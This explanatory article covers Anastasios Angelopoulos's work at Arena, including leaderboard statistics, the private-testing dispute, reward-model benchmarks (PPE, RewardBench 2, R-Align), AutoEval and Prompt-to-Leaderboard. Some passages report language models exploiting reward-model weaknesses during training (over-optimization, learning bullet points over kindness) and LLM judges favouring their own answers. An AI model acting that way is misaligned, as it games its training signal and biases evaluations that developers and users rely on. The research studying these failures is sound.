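# Anastasios Angelopoulos's work on Prompt-to-Leaderboard and the evaluation of reward models

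## What are Arena votes, and what can they be used to learn?

Anastasios Angelopoulos is a statistician and the co-founder and chief executive of Arena, a company that runs a public website for comparing AI models. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) and votes for the better answer. The company uses these votes to compute a ranking that AI developers and the press follow closely. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026.

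Angelopoulos and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have put the votes to other uses, notably in two papers with Evan Frick as first author. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (October 2024), Frick, Li and colleagues looked for low-compute tests of reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (February 2025), Frick, Chen and colleagues trained a language model to predict, from a single prompt, how other models would rank on it, a method they call P2L. Angelopoulos is the fifth of nine authors on the reward model paper and one of six equal contributors on P2L.

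Both papers address the limits of averages. An overall ranking averages over everything people ask, so it may not identify the best model for a particular job. Only 0.6% of requests on Arena involve SQL, the language for querying databases. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, and that Arena would have to collect about a million votes in total to get them. Similarly, a reward model's average accuracy measures how often it picks the better of two answers, but a developer wants to know how good a language model will be after training with that reward model.

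### Battles and the Arena score

In a battle, a person writes a prompt, two models answer it, and the person votes. The site suggests no topics. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), people who cannot decide after the first answers may keep chatting with both models until they can, or vote "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, with 77% of the conversations in English. By June 2026 it had more than 82 million votes.

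Raw win rates would make a poor ranking, because some models face harder opponents than others. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor one number for its strength, its coefficient. Writing $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ for the coefficients of models A and B, the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

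Two models with equal coefficients each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. The fitting procedure finds the coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding the same amount to every coefficient doesn't change these chances, so only the differences between coefficients matter.

The Arena score is the coefficient on a scale borrowed from chess. Arena's code, which bryanyzhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, walks through, uses a starting value of 1000 and a scale of 400 in base 10, which amounts to

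$$\text{score} = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta$$

A model with a 100-point lead should then win $1/(1 + 10^{-100/400})$ of its decided votes, or about 64%. A 20-point lead means about 53%. Few users would notice that difference in a day's work, but it can put two models several places apart on the ranking.

The site originally used Elo, the chess system that updates ratings after each game. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry coefficients because they are better for statistical estimation. For simplicity, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that each competitor has the same strength in every battle, whether the prompt is for a poem or a database query. P2L instead lets the coefficients depend on the prompt.

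### Learning from the answer or from the prompt

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Developers train it on pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, so that it scores the preferred answer higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. It doesn't score answers during training, but developers can use a reward model beforehand to choose which answer in each pair counts as preferred.

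The language model therefore learns any errors in the reward model. Frick and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive to check a reward model the obvious way, by training a language model with it and evaluating the result. When Arena announced Frick and colleagues' benchmark, it put the cost of such training runs at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

P2L also learns from battles, but its input is the prompt alone, and its output is one coefficient for each model on a fixed list. A reward model takes the text of the answer as input, with no information about which model wrote it. It can therefore score an answer from a new model, whereas P2L cannot rank that model until someone retrains it on battles that include the model. P2L can make its prediction before any model has answered, so it is suitable for a router, a system that decides which of several models answers each prompt.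 However, it cannot detect when a usually strong model has given a bad answer.

### What Angelopoulos says the votes measure

Angelopoulos has made fairly large public claims for the votes. In January 2026, when the company raised $150 million, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him as saying that judging AI's utility requires putting it "in the hands of real users". That June, he told Arena's users in *$100M in eight months* that their votes were "guiding AI towards your values" and compared this to democracy, saying that "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people".

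A battle records that one person, having just read two answers, liked one of them better, which is not the same as measuring utility or values. The votes also represent only people who choose to visit Arena. The comparison with democracy seems to fit the overall leaderboard better than P2L, because an election has to produce one result for everybody, while people with different work can use different models.

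Angelopoulos and his co-authors make that second case in the P2L paper, where they propose combining the rankings for all the prompts in a person's or company's history to find the best model for that user. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $100M to become the people's voice* (2025), a summary of an interview with Angelopoulos, describes a similar commercial pitch, in which votes are the way to learn which models work best for specific enterprise tasks.

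In September 2025, Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that provides model developers and other companies with analyses based on users' feedback and samples of that feedback. By June 2026 the company reported annualized revenue of $100 million, although The Next Web (2026) noted that this is not recurring revenue in the usual sense, because customers pay for what they consume. Two co-authors of both papers also have a stake in the business as co-founders. AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards* lists Wei-Lin Chiang as chief technology officer and Ion Stoica as chairman. Arena sells services to developers whose models it ranks, which is part of why the fairness of the ranking became contentious.

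### The dispute over private testing and access to data

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which draws on records of 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they say their own experience of submitting models prompted the study.

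Singh and colleagues object mainly to private testing, in which developers can enter unreleased models under code names, see how they score, and release only the one they like best. They counted 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Separately, Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that one Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference.

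Testing many variants inflates the winner's score even if the variants are equally good, because each score is partly luck and the developer keeps the highest. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two versions that differed scored 1097 and 1059. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points (a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants).

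Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on the spread the researchers chose between variants. It estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation supports a number of that size. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 identical models should be a little over two standard errors too high. Arena also pointed out that the uncertainty intervals for the identical pair overlap. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer allowed to keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

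The two estimates probably measure different things. Arena's 11 points seems to reflect only luck, while the simulated variants also differ in underlying strength. After release, a variant loses any gain from luck but keeps any real advantage with Arena's voters. Arena regards finding the stronger variant as a service to developers and the public. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that Arena's first response skipped the central issue, that companies could pick the best result while the other scores stayed hidden.

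Arena has since acted on part of this. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 models tested anonymously before release have carried a "preliminary" tag until they receive enough fresh votes. This addresses the role of luck in their scores. But according to Arena's *FAQ*, a model still gets a public score only when its developer releases it, so Arena has not met Singh and colleagues' demand that it publish every result.

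Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source ones received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models account for 40.9% when open-weight models are included. Singh and colleagues' two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total but disagree about whether the distribution is fair. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest share for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

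Singh and colleagues tested whether access to this data helps by training three versions of a small language model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from Arena. Their win rates against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell slightly. Arena correctly replied that ArenaHard is judged by a language model, not by human votes, so the result does not show a gain of that size on the live site. The result is still good evidence that Arena's prompts and preferences have regularities a model can learn. Singh and colleagues consider this a weakness, but P2L and reward models trained on votes need those regularities to work.

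For those uses, uneven coverage is a more serious concern than private testing. A vote between two code-named variants is still a real preference between two answers, whatever the developer does with the score. Uneven coverage leaves some models and subjects with few votes to learn from. Singh and colleagues cite a release of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none mentioning Chaucer.

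### How much of a vote is style?

A voter may also prefer an answer for its presentation. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two, on the grounds that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". They added style to the Bradley-Terry model as if it were another competitor with a strength of its own:

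$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z)}}$$

Here $z$ lists the differences in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ holds the weight of each difference. The style features are length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The length feature is the difference in length divided by the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens (word fragments) count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

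Length had by far the largest effect. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. The next spring, Angelopoulos and his co-authors extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Arena now publishes several rankings both with and without style control.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted score does not measure substance alone. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and often better, and the regression may attribute some of that improvement to length. The effect of style also varies, and a single set of style weights averages it over prompts. In August 2025 Arena returned to the plain Bradley-Terry model for its web search ranking after noticing that style had a different effect there.

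It is harder to tell how closely the votes track correctness. Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between ordinary voters and experts. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in the matter, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected from coin tosses if every vote had a winner. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing how close the battles were, but Surge gave examples of voters rewarding invented facts, a kind of error that style control cannot remove. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

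A reward model trained on votes can learn directly to reward voters' preference for length or bullet points, because it takes the answer as input, and RLHF will then push a language model towards those features. P2L does not take the answer as input, so it can only learn that certain named models tend to win on certain kinds of prompt, including any advantage they owe to their style.

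## Can a reward model be judged without training a language model on it?

Testing a reward model without training a language model on it is useful only if the reward models that do well on the test also produce better language models. RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark for reward models in 2024, left the study of that link to later research. Frick and colleagues built a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), and then trained nine language models to see which of its measurements predicted their performance.

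### What PPE measures

The first of PPE's two datasets contains 16,038 Arena votes on answers from 20 well-known models. Frick and colleagues drew these votes from a sample of 50,000 battles in which each model appeared about equally often. They favoured models that had been through RLHF because they expected those models' answers to be harder for reward models to judge.

The second set has 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check. They come from five existing benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (following precise instructions). For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 answers. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, which removes very easy questions and lucky guesses. Because all 32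 answers come from the same model, a reward model cannot do well just by favouring the style of a stronger model. It has to find the correct answer among similar ones, much as it would when used to train a language model.

The simplest measurement is pairwise accuracy. For the human votes, this is the share of battles, excluding ties, in which the reward model scores the voter's preferred answer higher. For the checkable prompts, it is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the correct answer above the incorrect one. Random guessing would get 50%. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6% of the human votes, and the best combination of LLM judges (general language models prompted to pick the better answer) matched 68.6%.

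Those numbers look less impressive beside a crude baseline that favours longer answers. It agreed with 59.8% of the votes, putting it ahead of five of the 13 real reward models. When voters preferred the shorter answer, the baseline agreed with them only 6% of the time. Its accuracy on the checkable prompts was 46%, so the second dataset gives some protection against reward models that have mostly learned to favour longer answers.

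Frick and colleagues also compute a ranking correlation from the same human votes. They use the reward model to pick the winner of every battle, rank the 20 models by the outcomes, and compare this ranking with the one from human votes. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The best-of-K curve shows what happens when a reward model has more answers to choose from. Let $S_K$ be $K$ sampled answers to a prompt, $\hat{R}(s)$ the reward model's score for answer $s$, and $g(s)$ equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The height of the curve at $K$ is

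$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,g\!\left(\arg\max_{s \in S_K} \hat{R}(s)\right)\right]$$

which is the chance that the highest-scoring answer is correct. At $K=1$ there is nothing to choose, so the curve starts at the language model's ordinary success rate. With a perfect reward model it can only rise, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a correct answer. But a larger sample is also more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. If that effect dominates, the curve falls.

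A falling curve is a sign of over-optimization, in which selecting more strongly for a high score makes the answers worse. RLHF also optimizes for high scores, so it carries the same risk. On answers from Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B-Reward peaked at 56.5% correct, averaged over the five benchmarks, and had dropped to 46.2% by $K=32$. Athene-RM-70B dropped only from 63.3% to 60.5%.

### The training experiment

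To find out which measurements matter, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. They collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Arena and the rest from MMLU-Pro and MATH, and had the original model write 16 answers to each. Every reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and an answer from a randomly chosen rank, the same for every reward model, became the rejected one. Frick and colleagues then trained each copy with DPO, which learns directly from such pairs, so the copies differed only in the reward model used.

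These nine models went onto Arena under code names for six days in September 2024, alongside three unmodified Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing. (Frick and colleagues write that 13 models took part, but their results list 12, which also fits the vote counts.)

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Ranking correlation | Arena score after training |
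|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

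The untrained model scored 1178, so four of the nine models trained from it did slightly worse. The uncertainty intervals overlap (each is about 10 points either way), so those four reward models may have done no harm, but they showed no benefit either. The best trained model scored 44 points above the worst, which corresponds to winning about 56% of decided votes between the two. The model trained with Nemotron, the largest reward model, came last.

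Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these scores. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77, which rose to 0.80 when they gave most weight to the prompt categories where each reward model was weakest. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit its reward model's weakness in any subject. Accuracy on the checkable prompts was a somewhat weaker predictor, and mathematics was the most informative of the five benchmarks.

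A reward model's ranking correlation predicted almost nothing about the performance of a language model trained on it. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of any reward model in PPE, but it ranked the 20 models best. This is possible because mistakes in individual battles can cancel out when thousands of battles go into a ranking. They cancel out less readily in DPO, which learns from each pair of answers.

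Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results. But Frick and colleagues deliberately chose reward models that did well on RewardBench, so it may still separate good reward models from bad ones, even if it fails to order the best few.

### How much can nine reward models show?

With nine data points, a correlation of 0.77 has a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.95. Even that interval is too optimistic, because Frick and colleagues calculated correlations for seven metrics in each of seven categories of human votes, and for five metrics on each of five benchmarks. The highest of so many correlations is usually partly due to luck, as is the highest of many test scores on Arena.

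The result also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models, which came first and second. The scores in the table give a correlation of 0.71 between accuracy and Arena score, but only 0.28 without the Athene pair. The two models are related and come from one team, so they are not really independent evidence. Four of PPE's nine authors had also worked on Athene, but voters didn't know which model was which, so this overlap is no reason to doubt the Athene scores.

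PPE's human votes also had an advantage over its other data, because the votes and the final scores both reflect the tastes of Arena's visitors. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final scores for style, their correlations with the human-vote metrics fell slightly, while their correlations with the correctness metrics did not change. A developer who cares mainly about correct answers might reasonably weight the checkable prompts more heavily than the headline correlation suggests.

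Finally, the experiment used one language model and one training method. Frick and colleagues ran DPO using only answers that the model had generated before training. In online methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reward model keeps scoring new answers as the language model changes, which gives the language model more opportunity to find and exploit the reward model's errors. Frick and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the best-of-K measurements may be more useful for online methods.

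### Why accuracy can fail in online training

A reward model can put every answer in the right order and still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved this for online training by looking at reward variance, a measure of how far apart the scores are for answers that the language model is likely to write. For a prompt $x$, a language model $\pi$ and a reward model $r$, it is

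$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

A reward model can have perfect accuracy and still train a language model slowly, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. The reward model might give nearly equal scores to all the likely answers and widely different scores only to answers that the language model almost never writes. Changing the probabilities of the likely answers then barely changes the expected score. Razin and colleagues showed that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start. Other things being equal, a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time 10 times longer.

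They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using ArmoRM (one of the nine reward models in PPE's training experiment) in place of true human preferences. They trained five ordinary reward models and built a sixth that ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. Although the sixth was perfectly accurate, it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with improvement in the true reward, while accuracy on a standard set of answers had a correlation of −0.51.

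That negative correlation does not establish a general rule, because the researchers designed one of the reward models in the calculation to be accurate but ineffective. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on, because a language model trained long enough on an inaccurate reward model may start to get worse by the true measure.

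PPE's training experiment could not have detected this problem. The DPO pairs depended only on how each reward model ordered the 16 answers, so the distances between scores had no effect. This may be part of why accuracy predicted the training results fairly well there.

Variance also depends on the language model being trained. Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models changed from one language model to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every language model.

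Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, mostly with one good answer and three bad ones. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and success at choosing. This fits a proof by Razin and colleagues that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for choosing among finished answers.

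The correlation was much weaker when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for PPO. Their starting language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on comparable data averaged 60.3. PPO raised the average to about the same level as DPO with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark. Scores below that range roughly predicted poor results, but within it a higher score made little difference.

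Some top-scoring reward models did much worse, often bringing no improvement. Developers usually make a reward model by retraining an existing language model, and these reward models had a different starting model from the language model they were used to train. Results were also worse when the prompts used to train the reward model didn't match those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe for a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one. They found the same gap between choosing answers and PPO with other benchmarks.

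A reward model that shares its origin with the language model can still fail to improve it, though. Judging by its name, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B comes from the same Llama release as the language model in PPE's experiment, and it brought no gain there. This doesn't contradict Malik and colleagues, because the training method was different, but it suggests that the lineage rule helps avoid only one kind of failure.

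### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The most direct challenge to PPE comes from reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human votes and had similar scores on two other benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same language model, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model's scores on tests of its abilities kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

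To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each vote and check whether the reward model's reasoning matched it. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly picks the kinder answer, but it does so because that answer has bullet points. On PPE, 62.4% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasoning that failed the check, compared with 36.9% for Qwen3-14B. A language model trained on judgments like the one in the example could plausibly learn to use more bullet points without becoming kinder.

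Two reward models are not much evidence, but Lai and colleagues also report correlations over a wider group that includes some they trained themselves. In that group, PPE accuracy correlated at only 0.22 with the results of training, compared with 0.96 for the share of verdicts that were correct and passed the reasoning check.

RRM-32B strongly affects the first of those numbers. For the six other reward models that Lai and colleagues tabulate, the correlation with accuracy is 0.65, while the correlation with the stricter measure is still 0.92. So PPE accuracy may work passably except on reward models like RRM-32B, which are the ones a developer would most want to be warned about. The stricter measure looks promising, but it relies on another language model's account of why people voted as they did, and it cannot assess an ordinary reward model that returns only a number.

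Given this and the PPO results, PPE accuracy is a reasonable way to discard weak reward models but a poor way to choose between two good ones. A developer who has narrowed the choice to a few reward models still needs to train the language model in question with each of them.

### AutoEval and the return of ranking correlation

Arena now uses a reward model for a different job, ranking new language models before people have voted on them. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the service, AutoEval, went live on 30 July 2026. Its reward model learned from millions of Arena votes. To score a new language model, Arena takes four steps:

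1. It samples prompts from live battles, together with an answer that another model gave to each.
2. The new model writes its own answer to the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and a formula turns the difference into a probability that the new answer would win. This counts as a fractional vote.
4. Arena combines these automatic votes with human votes on the other models and calculates an Arena score in the usual way.

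The result takes less than an hour and carries an "AutoEval" label until enough people have voted.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score every model released afterwards. The ranking correlation between the automatic and live scores was above 0.98, and most of the automatic scores fell well within the uncertainty intervals of the live ones. In comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their live scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. Arena considers models within 5 points of each other indistinguishable even with human votes.

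Ranking correlation suits AutoEval, even though PPE found it nearly useless for judging reward models used to train language models. In training, a reward model has to tell apart several answers from the same language model. AutoEval only has to put different language models in order, which is what ranking correlation measures. Mistakes on individual prompts matter little as long as they don't consistently favour particular models. A model with a 10-point lead wins only about 51% of decided votes, so AutoEval must be averaging out a great many uncertain judgments to detect that lead.

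The breakdown by gap size is more informative than the 0.98 correlation. Ranking correlations tend to be high whenever some models are much better than others, and the best LLM judges in PPE had already reached 0.97 in 2024.

Arena says its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than LLM judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In PPE, the best judges slightly outperformed the best reward model. Arena's large supply of recent votes probably accounts for much of the change. The comparison also favors the reward model, because it is tested on the same kind of votes it was trained on.

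LLM judges have another weakness as a basis for rankings. Arena (2026) reported in September that they choose their own answers 70% more often than humans choose them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that such a preference might reflect the better answers of stronger models. Comparing judges with human voters partly answers this objection, because voters should also prefer the better answers, but a judge may notice an error that voters miss. Still, a consistent bias towards one competitor is the worst kind of error for a ranking, because more votes will not average it out.

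Good results for AutoEval do not show that its reward model would be useful for training other models. Arena has also begun to use votes for training, and there it has returned to the expensive test of training models and evaluating them. In October 2026 it described training image generators on 5 million votes combined with explicit scoring criteria. It evaluated them on its live leaderboard, where one of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place.

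## How does Prompt-to-Leaderboard turn one prompt into a ranking?

Frick and colleagues reject ranking models on SQL by fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to the SQL battles, because this would take about a million votes. A ranking for table joins, one small part of SQL, would take even more. The approach fails for a single prompt, because hardly any prompt comes up often enough to rank dozens of models on it.

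P2L gets around this by using votes on other prompts. A language model already represents a question about joining two tables as similar to other database questions and, less closely, to programming questions in general. A vote on one prompt can therefore inform the prediction for another, without anyone having to set boundaries between categories.

### The model and its training

P2L keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but lets every coefficient depend on the prompt. If $\theta_A(z)$ is the coefficient of model A on prompt $z$, the predicted chance that B beats A is

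$$P(B \text{ beats } A \mid z) = \sigma\big(\theta_B(z) - \theta_A(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If each model's coefficient had to be the same for every prompt, the formula would be the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and fitting it to the votes would produce the average leaderboard. The average leaderboard is therefore a special case of P2L, and it is the best ranking available without using the prompt.

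To build a P2L model, Frick and colleagues start with a small language model that can already follow instructions. Its last layer normally gives a score to every possible next token. They remove that layer and put in a new one, with random initial weights and one output for each ranked model. The code on LMArena's page for the smallest P2L model shows how this works. The language model reads the prompt together with a special marker token and produces a list of numbers, $h(z)$, at the marker's position. The new layer then computes

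$$\theta_A(z) = w_A \cdot h(z) + b_A$$

Here $h(z)$ describes the prompt, $w_A$ roughly describes the prompts that suit model A, and $b_A$ is the part of A's strength that doesn't depend on the prompt.

Training fits all of these to the votes at once. If P2L gave B a 70% chance of winning and B wins, the update raises $\theta_B(z)$ and lowers $\theta_A(z)$ in proportion to 30%. If A wins, the update goes the other way in proportion to 70%, so it is more than twice as strong. The update also changes the weights that produce $h(z)$, which shifts the coefficients on similar prompts too.

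Frick and colleagues trained P2L on up to 1.5 million battles among 130 models, going through the data once. They used six starting models, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Even the largest is much smaller than most of the models it ranks, but P2L only needs to recognize what sort of prompt it is given, not answer it.

### Ties and bad answers

The formula above has no place for a vote of "tie" or "both are bad". Throwing those votes away would waste data, and a "both are bad" vote is informative, since it suggests that the prompt is hard. Frick and colleagues handle all four kinds of vote with what they call a grounded Rao-Kupper model, after a 1967 method for ties. It works with strengths $\varphi_A = e^{\theta_A(z)}$, which are always positive, and a tie parameter $\lambda \geq 1$ that P2L also predicts from the prompt:

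$$P(A) = \frac{\varphi_A}{\varphi_A + \lambda\varphi_B + 1}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{\varphi_B}{\varphi_B + \lambda\varphi_A + 1}, \qquad P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + \varphi_A + \varphi_B}$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie.

The 1 in each denominator is the strength of an imaginary third competitor that stands for a bad answer. When $\lambda = 1$, ties are impossible and the three competitors split the votes in proportion to strength. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A gets 60% of the votes, B gets 20% and "both are bad" gets 20%. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.5 turns some of the two models' wins into ties, so A gets about 55%, B 15% and ties 10%, while "both are bad" stays at 20%.

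The imaginary competitor also gives the coefficients an absolute meaning. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, only differences between coefficients matter, which correspond to ratios between strengths, so strengths of 0.3 and 0.1 would give the same prediction as 3 and 1. In the grounded model, with $\lambda$ still at 1.5, the weaker pair would get a "both are bad" vote 71% of the time.

Frick and colleagues see P2L as one case of a general method, prompt-to-regression, in which a language model outputs the parameters of any standard statistical model. Ordinary least squares would suit feedback on a continuous scale, and Poisson regression would suit counts. They also suggest predicting a model's cost or response time for a given prompt.

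P2L uses a statistical idea that Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani described in 1993, the varying-coefficient model, which is a regression whose coefficients change with another variable. For example, the effect of schooling on wages might vary smoothly with age. In P2L, the other variable is the text of a prompt, which the fitting methods of 1993 could not handle. Frick and colleagues call varying-coefficient models the closest earlier work, and believe they are the first to use a large pre-trained model for the varying coefficients and train all the parts together.

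### From one prompt to many

A company choosing a model cares about all the prompts its staff will write, so it needs one ranking for the whole collection. Averaging each model's coefficients over the prompts gives misleading results. Suppose model A beats model B 90% of the time on one prompt and 40% on another. If the two prompts are equally common, A wins 65% of the votes. But the differences between their coefficients are 2.20 and −0.41, and the average, 0.90, corresponds to a win rate of 71%.

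With more prompts, averaging the coefficients can pick the wrong winner. If A wins 99% of the time on one prompt and 20% on each of two others, it wins only 46% of votes overall, but the averaged coefficients give it a predicted win rate of 65%. The same change in win rate moves the coefficient more near 0% or 100% than near 50%, so a single lopsided prompt can outweigh several moderate ones.

Frick and colleagues therefore average win rates. For each prompt and each pair of models, P2L predicts how often one would beat the other. The researchers fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to these predicted rates as if they were votes. They don't need to simulate individual votes, because fitting the probabilities directly gives the same answer. If P2L's coefficients were exactly right, the result would match the ranking from an unlimited number of real votes on the same mix of prompts.

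P2L can rank models using one user's prompt history, which Frick and colleagues call a personalized ranking. This ranking reflects only what the user asks, because P2L doesn't use information about who cast each vote. Two people with identical questions get identical rankings, even if one likes long, chatty answers and the other can't stand them.

### Tests against held-out votes

The main test used 41,507 battles among 34 frequently used models, and P2L was not trained on any of these battles. Frick and colleagues scored each method by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual vote, so lower scores are better. They compared P2L with the average leaderboard and with a constant prediction that gives every outcome the same probability.

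P2L did better than both the average leaderboard and the constant prediction at every size, and it improved with more data and larger starting models. The best version's lead over the average leaderboard was several times that leaderboard's lead over the constant prediction, so knowing the prompt helped much more than knowing which models are better on average.

The predictions are still weak in absolute terms. The constant prediction, which gives each of the four possible votes a 25% probability, has a loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Frick and colleagues plot their results on a scale from 1.15 to 1.35 without printing exact values. Even a loss of 1.15 means the model typically gives the actual vote a probability of only 32%. Much of the remaining error is probably unavoidable, because strong models often give similar answers and voters' tastes differ.

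Some of the gain may also have little to do with ranking. P2L can learn that certain prompts attract many ties or "both are bad" votes, which lowers the loss even if the order of the models never changes. The average leaderboard can't adjust for this. Separate results for votes that picked a winner would show how much of the gain comes from the ranking. A router benefits only from the ranking, so the live trials of P2L routers are a useful check.

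Frick and colleagues say that the improvement with scale follows a power law, as it does for language models in general. The model sizes span about a fiftyfold range, but the chart of training data runs only from 250,000 to 1.5 million battles, which is a rather narrow range for establishing a power law.

Frick and colleagues also tested the combined rankings. For two large categories, mathematics and Chinese, they fitted ordinary rankings to the held-out votes. They then built P2L rankings from growing random samples of prompts in each category and measured how far the predicted win rates differed from those of the held-out rankings. With 100 to 250 prompts, the difference was close to that of an ordinary ranking fitted to all the category's training votes. The sampled prompts don't need votes, so a company could rank models for its purposes with a few hundred prompts from its logs.

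A good result on this test doesn't guarantee one for less common topics such as table joins, because mathematics and Chinese are common on Arena and P2L had plenty of relevant votes to learn from. A combined ranking can also look accurate despite errors on individual prompts, because those errors can cancel out, as reward models' errors did in PPE's ranking correlations.

### Strengths and weaknesses by topic

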